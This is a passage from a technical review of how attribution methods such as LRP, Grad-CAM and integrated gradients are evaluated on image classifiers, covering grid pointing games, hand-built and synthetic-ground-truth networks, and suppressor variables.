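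At the last convolutional layer, gradient×input and integrated gradients were about as good as Grad-CAM. At the input, Grad-CAM's median score fell below 0.25, and its maps showed edges in all four photographs. Only LRP scored highly at all three depths. The same pattern held across every layer of the seven networks. This result is stronger evidence than the tests by LRP's inventors, because Schiele's group, which invented the grid pointing game, had no LRP method of its own to promote.

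Gradient×input thus points to the right photograph at the last convolutional layer but seems not to at the input. Rao and colleagues showed that the input maps still contain much of the information by blurring the signed maps, so that nearby positive and negative values cancelled. On VGG19, blurring greatly improved both gradient×input and integrated gradients. With a 257-pixel window on a grid 448 pixels wide, integrated gradients at the input did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. With a 129-pixel window, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78.

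This matters for the epsilon rule because its maps are nearly the same as those of gradient×input. The relevance of neighbouring pixels can add up to the right answer even when the score, which ignores negative relevance, is close to chance. The toy network with two objects had the same problem under LRP-0.

Blurring improves gradient×input in some networks, but it hardly helped on ResNet152 or on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suspect batch normalisation is the cause because it centres its outputs around zero. They think the sign of an input, and so of its contribution, then becomes more or less arbitrary, and the evidence for or against a class ends up in the biases, which don't correspond to any pixel.

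### From the epsilon rule to the positive-only rule

The LRP results so far come from a composite that uses the epsilon rule (ε = 0.25) in the fully connected layers, the positive-only rule in the convolutions and the box rule at the input. To find out which part matters, Rao and colleagues replaced the positive-only rule with the gamma rule on VGG19 and ResNet152. They set γ to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, and to its infinite limit, which is the positive-only rule. The maps localised well at every depth when γ was 0.1 or more, but poorly when it was 0.01 or less, especially at the input.

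A rough calculation shows why the change comes between 0.01 and 0.1. Take a path through the convolutions of VGG19 that contains eight negative contributions, about half of its steps. Only positive contributions gain the factor 1 + γ, so if one ignores the denominators, this path's weight relative to an all-positive path shrinks by a factor of (1 + γ)⁸ compared with LRP-0:

| γ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Infinite |
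|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight that remains | 99% | 92% | 47% | 17% | 0% |

At 0.01 the paths with mixed signs, which produce the specks, are almost intact. At 0.25 most of their weight is gone.

Rao and colleagues attribute the high scores to the sign of the relevance. At the last convolutional layer, the epsilon rule has already put positive relevance on the correct photograph and negative relevance on others. The positive-only rule preserves these signs down to the pixels because all its shares are positive. The convolutions below the last one therefore have little influence on whether a pixel's relevance is positive or negative.

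A high score is therefore good evidence about the top of the network but only weak evidence about the rest. Grad-CAM is the extreme case, since it ignores the lower layers completely and still scores well. Suppose grass in a horse photograph weakens a neuron that detects legs. The grass then counts against "horse", but the positive-only rule assigns it no relevance at that neuron, and the map's score doesn't drop. Rao and colleagues list this neglect of negative evidence within the network as a problem for future work.

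The result is also more consistent with rank-one convergence than it first appears. The grid pointing game scores only whole regions, so a map whose details don't depend on the target class, like those from the VGG-16 composites that Sixt and colleagues tested, can still score close to 1.

Counting negative relevance as well is one way to make the test stricter, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) does this for mosaics. Focus corresponds to precision, the share of positive answers that are right, and negative relevance allows further measures. Arias-Duart and colleagues had already suggested recall, which would count negative relevance on a target photograph as a miss. In the example, recall would penalise a map that correctly showed the grass as evidence against "horse".

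### When relevance in the wrong cell is right

Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds, at the top left and bottom right. The network had classified each photograph correctly on its own. When they used occlusion to explain the score for the top-left dog's breed, both dogs received relevance. Since occlusion measures actual changes in the score, features of the second dog did raise the score for the first dog's breed. The grid pointing game counts the second dog's relevance as an error. When they disconnected the cells, the second dog could no longer affect the score, and occlusion assigned it no relevance.

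Choosing confidently classified photographs does not prevent such cases. A probability of 0.99 only means that the right class scores at least ln 99, or about 4.6, higher than any other class. A photograph of a husky could score 20 for "husky" and 15 for "malamute", and would then add considerable evidence for "malamute" to the grid.

Arias-Duart and colleagues used this weakness to find biases, by inspecting the Grad-CAM maps for pairs of classes with a low Focus. In one mosaic, the map for "peacock" marked the round scale on an iguana's jaw, which resembles the eye-shaped spots on a peacock's feathers. Focus was 0.49 there, but 0.82 in another mosaic of the same classes, where the scale was hardly visible. Low scores for "classroom" against "kindergarten" came from classrooms without tables. If the maps are right, a low Focus in such cases results from the network's behavior rather than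 a fault in the attribution method. In the peacock case, one could test this by painting over the scale and measuring Focus again.

Methods that remove parts of the image offer some evidence of how often wrong cells really contribute, because they measure effects on the class score directly. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) compared 13 such methods on 500 ordinary grids each for ResNet-50 and VGG16. KernelSHAP, which hides many regions at once and estimates the effect of each, put 85% of its positive relevance in the right cell. WaFR, the paper's own method, reached 91%. This suggests that in these networks most of the positive evidence for a class lies in its own photograph, so maps that put very little positive relevance there are unlikely to be faithful.

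However, the figures are less exact than they look, because the share depends on how a method hides pixels and treats small effects, as well as on the network. Once WaFR has found small regions that matter, it gives no positive relevance to anything else, which raises its share. Occlusion also measures the effect of removal but reached only 66%, and RISE reached only 28%. Danese and colleagues did not include LRP.

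### The last layer can change the score more than the method does

If the map mostly gets its signs from the top of the network, changing the top should change the map's localization score. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this by changing the last layer without changing the network's predictions. The score of class *c* is w_c·a, where *a* is the vector of features that reaches the last layer. Adding the same vector Δw to the weights of every class changes every class score by Δw·a. The softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so every probability stays the same. Gairola and colleagues built two such last layers for one network and explained the class "bighorn" with LRP. The two maps scored 65.7% and 11.9% in the grid pointing game.

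They present this as a case of equivalent models with different explanations. It is milder than the failure of implementation invariance discussed earlier, because the models' class scores differ and only their probabilities agree. Each map may be faithful to its own model's score. The maps differ because attribution methods explain the score before the softmax, and ordinary cross-entropy training leaves part of that score undetermined. An LRP variant that explained the difference between two class scores would cancel the shift.

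Training can also remove the freedom. Binary cross-entropy turns each class score into a separate yes-or-no probability, so a high score for an absent class increases the loss even if the right class scores higher. Gairola and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks that others had pretrained without class labels, froze them and trained only a new last layer, once with each loss.

| Pretraining | LRP score with cross-entropy | LRP score with binary cross-entropy |
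|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

With the same LRP method and the same frozen layers, scores can differ by up to 40 percentage points, which is as large as many published differences between attribution methods. Scores for different networks are therefore hard to compare, even if the networks are equally accurate. Gairola and colleagues found no consistent gain for gradient×input or Grad-CAM in ordinary networks. Grad-CAM and LRP can thus behave differently in a residual network, even though they agreed closely on ResNet-18 in the mosaics.

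### Vision transformers

Most of these results concern convolutional networks, where each position in the feature map mainly reflects the corresponding part of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector. In every layer, attention lets each vector incorporate information from all the others. One photograph in a grid can therefore affect the representation of another from the first layer on.

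Wróbel and colleagues ran the grid pointing game on four vision transformers, using 500 grids of four photographs each. AttnLRP extends LRP with rules for attention. Chefer-LRP combines the attention maps of all layers, weighted by gradients, and produces one value per patch. Their own method, DAVE, treats the attention weights as constants when it computes the gradient, then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image.

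| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 60% | 64% | 66% | 51% |
| AttnLRP | 58% | 55% | 54% | 37% |
| Chefer-LRP | 55% | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 40% | 36% | 32% | 37% |
| Gradient×input | 33% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

As in convolutional networks, gradient×input is only a little better than chance, and special propagation rules help a good deal. AttnLRP's advantage almost disappears on DINO, the only network pretrained without labels. Wróbel and colleagues trained its last layer with cross-entropy, which may explain the result because cross-entropy leaves part of the class score undetermined. Gairola and colleagues found that Chefer's method improved from 31% to 43% on a DINO transformer when they switched to binary cross-entropy. Neither group tested whether the switch also improves AttnLRP.

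Even at the best of these scores, a third or more of the positive relevance falls on the wrong photographs. Some of that relevance may be faithful, because a transformer freely mixes information between patches. Rao and colleagues left transformers to future work, so their disconnected grids do not settle whether it is.

Explanations can score higher in transformers of a different design. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) describes networks whose layers respond strongly only when their weights point in the same direction as the input. For each image, the network's weights combine into a single linear map, which serves as the explanation. In the tests by Wróbel and colleagues, these built-in explanations scored 80% and 88% for two B-cos transformers. Part of this may be due to how the last layer is trained, rather than to the B-cos design. In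 the experiments by Gairola and colleagues, the built-in explanations of a B-cos transformer scored 61% when its last layer was trained with cross-entropy and 84% with binary cross-entropy.

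## Images and networks whose important parts are known

Grid tests show whether relevance reaches the right photograph, but not whether it reaches the right parts of the object in it. Judging this requires knowing which parts the network uses. Designing the images is not enough to establish that, because a trained network may solve the task with only some of the features the designer had in mind. Researchers have tried to establish it by setting a network's weights by hand, and by removing parts of an image and measuring how a trained network's output changes.

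### Full accuracy from half the objects

*AttributionLab* demonstrates the problem with a training set of only two images, one per class. One image shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other shows a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. After training, the network classified both images correctly. The researchers then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. Accuracy was still 100% on the edge objects but only 50% on the central ones, no better than guessing.

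The researchers conclude that the network ignores the central objects completely. If so, scoring against a ground-truth mask that covered both objects would penalise a faithful map. The demonstration shows that this can happen, but two training images do little to make a network learn about shapes in general. An accuracy of 50% on two images also means only that the network gave both central objects the same label, and its class scores for them may still have differed.

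In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 3,000 images of shapes pasted onto textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT put 94% to 96% of their relevance inside the shape for a convolutional network. When some shapes appeared mostly on particular backgrounds, this share fell to 50% to 53%. For a vision transformer, it was 68% to 71% with balanced backgrounds. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer combines information from the whole image more freely, but the maps could also be less accurate for transformers.

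The objection applies less to the colour questions in CLEVR-XAI, because only the target's own pixels show its colour, but the questions don't establish which of those pixels the network uses.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

*AttributionLab* uses weights chosen to carry out a known procedure instead of training the network. In the main version, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the correct class is the colour with the most pixels. The network detects each colour and then counts its pixels.

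The colour detector is built from units that respond to a single brightness value:

I>i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I_N(x) = ReLU(I>N−1(x) − I>N(x))

For whole numbers, I>i(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To recognise the number 5, the network therefore subtracts "greater than 5" from "greater than 4". The result is 1 − 0 = 1 for an input of 5, 0 − 0 = 0 for 4 and 1 − 1 = 0 for 6. A detector for orange, with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0, combines three of these units:

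C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I₂₅₅(r) + I₁₂₇(g) + I₀(b) − 2)

If all three values match, the result is 3 − 2 = 1. If only two match, it is 0.

Convolutional layers then add up these 1s into a single number, the class score for "orange". In the simplest version, every weight in these layers is 1. Another version uses irregular weights to look more like a trained network. Several kernels with weights wᵢⱼ process the same pixels, and the next layer combines their outputs with weights mᵢ, chosen so that Σᵢ wᵢⱼmᵢ = 1 at every position *j*. The irregularities cancel, and each pixel still counts once. Adding or removing any orange pixel changes the score by exactly 1, so all orange pixels matter equally.

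The ground truth is also signed. If orange wins, orange pixels have the value +1, pixels of the other three colours −1 and the background 0. The negative values come from the softmax, because an extra blue pixel lowers the probability of "orange" without changing the "orange" score.

However, giving all the losing colours the same −1 is a simplification. An extra pixel of a losing colour lowers the probability of "orange" in proportion to that colour's own probability. With 60 orange, 50 blue, 20 green and 10 red pixels, a blue pixel has e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times the effect of a green one. A map strictly faithful to the probability would show almost nothing on the green and red pixels, and would therefore score lower against the ground truth.

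### Precision and recall with signs

To compare a map *a* with the ground truth *g*, the researchers use soft versions of precision and recall:

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

The map is first rescaled so that its highest positive value is 1 and its lowest negative value is −1. Precision is then the same as mass accuracy for absolute values. Recall, unlike mass accuracy, falls when a map leaves out part of the mask. Suppose four pixels in the mask receive 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one pixel outside it receives 1. Precision is 2/3 = 0.67 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.57.

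The rescaling makes recall sensitive to outliers. If one of 100 masked pixels has ten times the relevance of each of the others, the others shrink to 0.1 and recall drops from 1 to 0.11, even though the map covers the whole mask.

The researchers calculate these scores separately for positive relevance, negative relevance, and all relevance with the signs ignored. This shows whether a method missed the pixels or found them but got their sign wrong.

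### Which methods failed, and why

The colour-counting network exposed different faults in different methods:

- Integrated gradients and occlusion were much less precise with a black baseline than with the true background colour, although the two colours look almost the same. The network has extra channels that react to any colour outside the dataset and disturb the count at random, in imitation of how trained networks respond to unfamiliar input. Black is one of those colours. The same effect distorts pixel-removal curves.
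- LIME hides random groups of superpixels, small connected regions of the image, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same value, so the quality of the map depended heavily on how the image was divided up.
- Grad-CAM found the winning colour but blurred it when enlarging its map, which lowered precision.
- DeepSHAP, a refinement of DeepLIFT, located the relevant pixels well but often gave them the wrong sign, even on neighbouring pixels of the same colour.

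A software fault may have contributed to the DeepSHAP result. Lee and colleagues found that Captum's version of DeepLIFT normalises in the wrong place when it explains the output of a softmax. On a hand-built network with some irrelevant inputs, the default code had an average error of 62.9. The error fell to 0 when they explained the class scores instead and normalised them as DeepLIFT's inventors recommend. The DeepSHAP maps in *AttributionLab* also explained the softmax output, but nobody has shown that the fault affected them.

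*AttributionLab* reports LRP results only in its appendices and does not name the propagation rule. In a simpler task, the network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. LRP had the best F1 score on this task, and LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were all nearly perfect on almost every image. Guided backpropagation also marked black pixels inside the patches.

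This result gives little basis for choosing one rule over another. The black pixels have the value zero, so any rule based on the contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ has perfect precision. The network also lacks the shattered gradients that make epsilon maps noisy in deep trained networks.

On the colour task, LRP marked the winning colour but not the pixels that counted against it. If LRP started from the class score, as it usually does, leaving those pixels blank was correct, because they affect only the probability. The same applies to Grad-CAM. A map of the difference between the "orange" and "blue" scores could show the blue pixels as negative.

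### Taking parts off a bird

Researchers don't need to set a network's weights by hand if they can measure what a trained network uses. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) made this possible with 50,500 computer-rendered pictures of birds from 50 invented species. All the birds have the same neutral body, to which one of 4 types of beak, 6 of wings, 4 of feet, 3 of eyes and 9 of tail are attached. Each species has a different combination of these parts. Lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary at random.

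The researchers remove a part by rendering the bird again without it. The training set also contains birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts fit. Since the network is trained on such birds, unfamiliar input does not explain changes in its output.

Hesse and colleagues add up the relevance on each part and compare the totals with the network's behaviour in three ways:

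- Completeness measures whether the parts that the map marks as important are enough for the right prediction, whether removing them changes the prediction, and whether the map leaves irrelevant parts and background objects unmarked.
- Correctness compares the order of the parts in the map with the order of their effects on the class score when each is removed. It is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so a random order scores 0.5.
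- Contrastivity uses two species that each share two different parts with the bird in the picture. The parts shared with a species should have more relevance in the map for that species than in the map for the other one.

Suppose that, ranked by their effect on the score, the parts are beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, and that, ranked by the map, they are beak, tail, wings, feet, eyes. The rank correlation is 0.8, and the correctness score is 0.9.

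The contrastivity score is also relevant to the earlier dispute about positive-only maps. If the map for one species is a brighter copy of the map for the other, one of the two comparisons succeeds and the other fails, so the score is 0.5. If the maps are identical, both comparisons fail and the score is 0. Unlike grid tests, this test would show whether a positive-only rule can separate the evidence for two classes within a single object.

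Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of method and network, but the only LRP variant was Chefer-LRP on a vision transformer. They did not test that rule or any ordinary LRP rule. Chefer-LRP's overall score, the average of the three measures, was the second highest, behind BagNet's 0.90. BagNet is a network that evaluates small patches of the image separately, so it has a natural map of its own. Because Chefer-LRP relies on attention maps, its success is little evidence about the epsilon, gamma or positive-only rules in convolutional networks.

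Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any of the three standard networks. Taking absolute values of its maps slightly raised completeness but lowered contrastivity, which is further evidence that negative relevance helps tell classes apart. Grad-CAM and RISE maps tended to be incomplete, perhaps because the parts are small. The methods' ranking differed between networks.

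Every method was weak on correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods find the important areas but cannot rank them reliably, or that a relevance map is too simple a summary of the network.

The design of the dataset may also matter. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts but only 50 species, so four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. By a rough calculation, the chance that another species still fits after one part is removed ranges from 4% for the eyes to 15% for the tail. In most cases, then, a well-trained network should stay just as certain of the species. Importance depends on how far the class score falls, and training with a softmax does not fully determine that score, as the experiments with different last layers showed. Small differences that training leaves undetermined could therefore decide the order of the parts.

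### The same birds as silhouettes

In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied part removal to black-and-white silhouettes of these birds. Some species look the same without colour, which left 47 classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 47,000 silhouettes until it reached an F1 score of 0.89, then compared relevance maps with the measured importance of each part. Their study covers nine attribution methods, but only six on images. They describe all nine as model-agnostic, although the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT need access to the network's internals. The nine do not include LRP, and DeepLIFT is the most similar method to it among them.

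The table gives two of their measures. Similarity is the overlap between the map and the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking score is roughly the chance that a pixel in an important part has more relevance than a random pixel, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Similarity | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
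| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME comes first on the ranking score but last on similarity. LIME and KernelSHAP both divide the image into superpixels that follow the outline of the bird, so they put little relevance on the background, which raises their ranking scores. They still assign the wrong importance to the parts within the bird. The similarity scores of the three gradient-based methods vary widely between images. Their standard deviation is about 0.43, close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1 with the same average, so many images must have scored near 0 and many others near 1.

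The silhouettes are also less carefully made than the original renderings, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove a part by setting its pixels to black. An eye in front of the head is invisible in a silhouette, but blacking it out leaves a hole in the head, which a bird without eyes would not have. The network may react to the hole, and this reaction would then count as the importance of the eye in the ground truth.

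Their experiment with tabular data shows how strongly the type of intervention can favour a method. The ground truth is the change in output when one input falls by 0.01. For such a small step, this is almost exactly the derivative multiplied by 0.01, so the gradient came first, with a similarity of 0.98. Integrated gradients reached 0.64, but it measures a different quantity, the effect of moving an input from a baseline to its actual value.

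### Shapes on crowded pages

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) returned to ordinary training but tried to make only one object in each image useful for classification. The object is a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Its colour, size, angle and position vary at random. The six combinations of shape and fill are the classes. All six use the same backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in the training images. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes.

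The mask contains the shape, and Domeniconi and colleagues treat any relevance on the background as an error, which is a little too strict. A round hat in the crowd might raise the score for "circle" even though hats do not predict the label, and a faithful map would then mark it. Networks can also use uninformative pixels to cancel noise, and researchers call pixels used this way suppressor variables. The mask still doesn't show which parts of the shape the network uses, since it may recognise a filled square by its corners alone.

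They included very small shapes to make the task hard for coarse maps. In a map of 7 by 7 positions, each position covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Even if all the relevance were spread evenly over the right position, only a quarter of it would fall on a square 16 pixels wide.

However, the experiment does not measure this effect. Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten attribution methods, none of them LRP, and compared each map with its mask to find out which evaluation measures agree best with the masks. They give no results for individual methods or shape sizes. They also applied the methods related to Grad-CAM at the end of the networks' earliest stage, where maps are much finer, typically 56 by 56. Grad-CAM's low score on small objects in CLEVR-XAI is therefore better evidence of the problem.

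They propose RefineCAM, which multiplies the maps from early and late layers, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every layer's map. They tested it on ImageNet photographs with a composite score that needs no mask. The score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on the transformer Swin-Tiny. It is still unknown whether RefineCAM finds small objects more accurately.

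### How trained networks differ from hand-built ones

A hand-built network gives the most certain ground truth, but it can work very differently from a trained one. For example, the output of the detector for brightness 5 rises from 0 at 4 to 1 at 5, then falls back to 0 at 6. A pixel of the right colour is exactly at the peak, where the gradient is undefined and the software sets it by convention. Trained networks usually respond to a range of similar colours.

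Lee and colleagues measured how much such differences matter by testing the same methods on hand-built networks and on networks trained for the same task. The tasks use ten or twenty numerical inputs instead of images. They did not test LRP, but gradient×input gives nearly the same result as LRP's epsilon rule in ReLU networks like these. Lower values are better, and the rows use different scales.

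| Property under test | Gradient×input, hand-built | Gradient×input, trained | DeepLIFT, hand-built | DeepLIFT, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that cancel one another | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inputs for which zero is meaningful | 11.9 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Stability under tiny changes | 1.9 | 96.6 | 1.9 | 17.5 |

Cancelling inputs caused larger errors in the hand-built networks. There, the conflict switches off a single hidden neuron, so its gradient is zero and neither input gets any relevance. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the conflict over several neurons, some of which stay active. In the stability test, results were far worse for the trained networks, especially with gradient×input. Hand-built networks can therefore exaggerate the errors from cancelling inputs and hide the instability that affects the epsilon rule in deep image networks.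 In the first two rows, some of the error in the trained networks arises because they did not learn the intended function exactly.

### Parts that matter together

Part removal avoids these problems by measuring the trained network itself, but removing one part at a time misses effects that depend on several parts. Suppose the score for a species is 10 if the bird has a red beak, a forked tail or both, and 0 otherwise. For a bird with both, removing either part changes nothing, so each has an importance of 0, although removing them together would lower the score to 0. If the score is 10 only when both parts are present, removing either one lowers it to 0, so each part has an importance of 10 and the total is twice the score.

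LRP divides the score among the parts, so it cannot reproduce these totals. When both parts are necessary, a map that gives each of them 5 still ranks them correctly against the rest of the bird. When either part is enough, the same map would look wrong, because any other part with a slight effect on the score would rank above the beak and the tail.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness score assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. They argue that testing joint effects would make little sense for now, because most explanation methods give each feature a single value. The dataset would still allow such a test, since five removable parts give only 32 versions of each bird. Running all of them through the network would show which parts matter only in combination.

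## Images that mix informative and uninformative features

A pixel that has no statistical link to the class on its own can still improve a network's predictions by helping to cancel noise in other pixels. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. For example, a patch of wall behind a dog doesn't indicate what kind of animal it is, but it does indicate how bright the lighting is, and a network can use that to correct the brightness of the animal. Someone who sets a network's weights by hand can leave suppressors out, but training favors weights that use them. Researchers disagree about whether assigning relevance to a suppressor is a mistake.

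### A two-pixel example

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked through a very small case. An image has two pixels, the label z is +1 or −1, and n is random noise:

x1 = z + n

x2 = n

A model that uses only x2 can do no better than guess. A model that uses only x1 does better, but the noise causes mistakes. The difference x1 − x2 equals z, so the best linear model has weights +1 on x1 and −1 on x2.

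The table shows the relevance of x1 and x2 in two images with the label +1, so the score is 1 in both. For the box rule, pixel values run from −5 to 5.

| Method | Noise of 3 (pixels 4 and 3) | Noise of −3 (pixels −2 and −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient×input and LRP-0 | 4, −3 | −2, 3 |
| Positive-only rule | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Box rule | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.27, 0.73 |

The epsilon rule gives almost the same values as LRP-0. In the image with negative noise, both mark x1 as evidence against the class, although only x1 contains information about the class. The positive-only rule assigns x2 no relevance in one image and all of it in the other. A different propagation rule can't solve the problem, because a rule uses only one image and one network, while the lack of a relationship between x2 and the label is a property of the whole dataset.

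Looking only at the most relevant features doesn't help either, because a suppressor can have a larger weight than an informative pixel. In a more general version of the two-pixel example, the noise in the informative pixel x1 has strength s1, the noise in the suppressor x2 has strength s2, and the two have a correlation of c. The best weight for x2 is then −c·s1/s2 times the weight for x1. If c is 0.8 and the noise in x1 is three times as strong as in x2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative pixel's in absolute value.

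The suppressor also appears important in tests that remove pixels. If the noise has a variance of 4, dropping x1 from the model raises its mean squared error from 0 to 5, and dropping x2 raises it to 4.

All the methods that Wilming and colleagues found to give x2 exactly zero use statistics of the training data. One of them, the Pattern method, computes the covariance of each pixel with the model's output, which is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. PatternAttribution applies the same idea to deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind several LRP rules, by using the estimated noise as the reference point. Here that point is (n, n), and the image differs from it by (z, 0), so x2 receives no relevance.

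In an earlier experiment with larger images, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on synthetic images that combined a class pattern, a distractor pattern and noise (*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*). Most of the methods they tested, including LRP, also failed to distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

### Small shapes on noisy backgrounds

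Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to neural networks and non-linear tasks. *Machine Learning* published the final version in 2024. The images have 64 by 64 grey pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, in the form of a T or an L. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, each image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, and the shape's values are added to the background.
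- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background values.
- In the task with moving shapes, a thinner T or L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, and each is added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign.

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. The smoothing is meant to create suppressors. A pixel just outside the T doesn't depend on the class, but it has nearly the same noise as a pixel inside, so a network can subtract one from the other to cancel the noise. The ground-truth mask contains only the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it covers the positions of both the T and the L, since a missing T is as informative as an L.

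Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a four-layer fully connected network, and a small convolutional network. They adjusted the strength of the shapes so that average accuracy reached at least 80%. The linear model could solve only the linear task.

The accuracies suggest that the models exploited the smoothed noise. The linear model classified 89.7% of images correctly on independent noise with a shape weight of 0.03, and 100% on smoothed noise with a weight of only 0.02. A fainter shape should be harder to detect unless the model cancels the noise by comparing nearby pixels. Some of those pixels may be inside the mask, at the blurred edges of the shapes, so the accuracies don't show how much the model relies on pixels outside the mask.

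Three scores compare the absolute values of each map with the mask. Two are mass accuracy and rank accuracy (which the study calls precision). The third is based on the earth mover's distance, the work needed to shift the relevance onto the mask, and has a maximum of 1, for a perfect match. It can be high even when a map misses the target completely. In the task with moving shapes, a map with the right shape but 20 pixels to one side would score 0.78. Its mass accuracy would be 0, so mass accuracy is the better measure of relevance on suppressors.

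### LRP, the other methods and the edge detectors

The study covers 16 attribution methods and four baselines that don't use the network: random numbers, the image itself and two edge detectors. One of the edge detectors, the Laplace filter, computes the difference between each pixel and its four neighbours.

LRP ran with Captum's default settings, so the results are for the epsilon rule in every layer. Clark and colleagues plotted the scores without reporting the numbers, and they found too much variation to name a best method. For any given combination of task, background and network, most methods scored about the same, and they do not discuss LRP as an exception. LIME did badly throughout. On independent noise, PatternAttribution had the highest mass accuracy for both the linear model and the fully connected network in the linear task, and for the fully connected network in the XOR task.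 It did badly when the shapes moved, probably because it relies on dataset averages, which blur a shape that has no fixed position.

On moving shapes with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat every attribution method for the fully connected network and nearly every one for the convolutional network. But these images favour edge detectors, because the shape has sharp edges and smoothed noise does not. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give the same explanation in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, and report that the filters failed on brain scans whose artificial lesions lack clear edges. Because the filter doesn't use the network at all, its success shows that a high score on this task is poor evidence of faithfulness.

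Smoothing the noise usually lowered the scores, most clearly the mass accuracy for moving shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. However, the shapes were also fainter on smoothed noise, with a weight of 0.375 instead of 0.575. Since the epsilon rule in effect multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, a fainter shape could lose relevance even without suppressors. Only the XOR task used the same weight on both kinds of noise.

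For moving shapes, the convolutional network's maps scored better than those of the fully connected network, although both networks classified almost every image on smoothed noise correctly (100% and 99.5%). In the multiplicative and XOR tasks, where the shapes have fixed positions, the fully connected network did relatively better. Clark and colleagues warn that users may not expect such different maps from equally accurate networks. But the maps may differ because the networks use different pixels. A convolutional network applies the same shape detector everywhere, while a fully connected one has separate weights for every position and may depend more on the background.

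### A correction for non-linear models

Gjølbye and colleagues tried to remove suppressors from maps of non-linear models. Their toy example has three inputs:

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

The label is positive if the signals s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best score is (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. Its derivative with respect to the suppressor x3 is s1 − s2, so the gradient almost always gives x3 some relevance.

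Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Approximate the network near the image with a linear model, for example with LIME.
2. Give more weight to training images that resemble the image.
3. Measure how strongly each pixel or group of pixels varies with the linear model's output across the weighted images.

Gjølbye and colleagues derive a relevance of exactly zero for x3. But their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it holds only if the neighbourhood in step 2 is wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the three inputs vary almost independently, and the method would return the linear model's weights.

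On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal beat the other methods in the XOR task and on most moving shapes. The exception was moving shapes with smoothed noise, where the edge detectors matched or beat it. The comparison did not include LRP. Every method's settings were tuned against the masks of a separate set of images.

### False positive or faithful?

Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical link to the label, because that is how people read relevance maps. They give the example of a model that diagnoses a disease from a physiological marker and the patient's sex. The disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the marker differs between them, so the model subtracts a different baseline for each sex. A doctor who sees relevance assigned to the patient's sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the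 disease.

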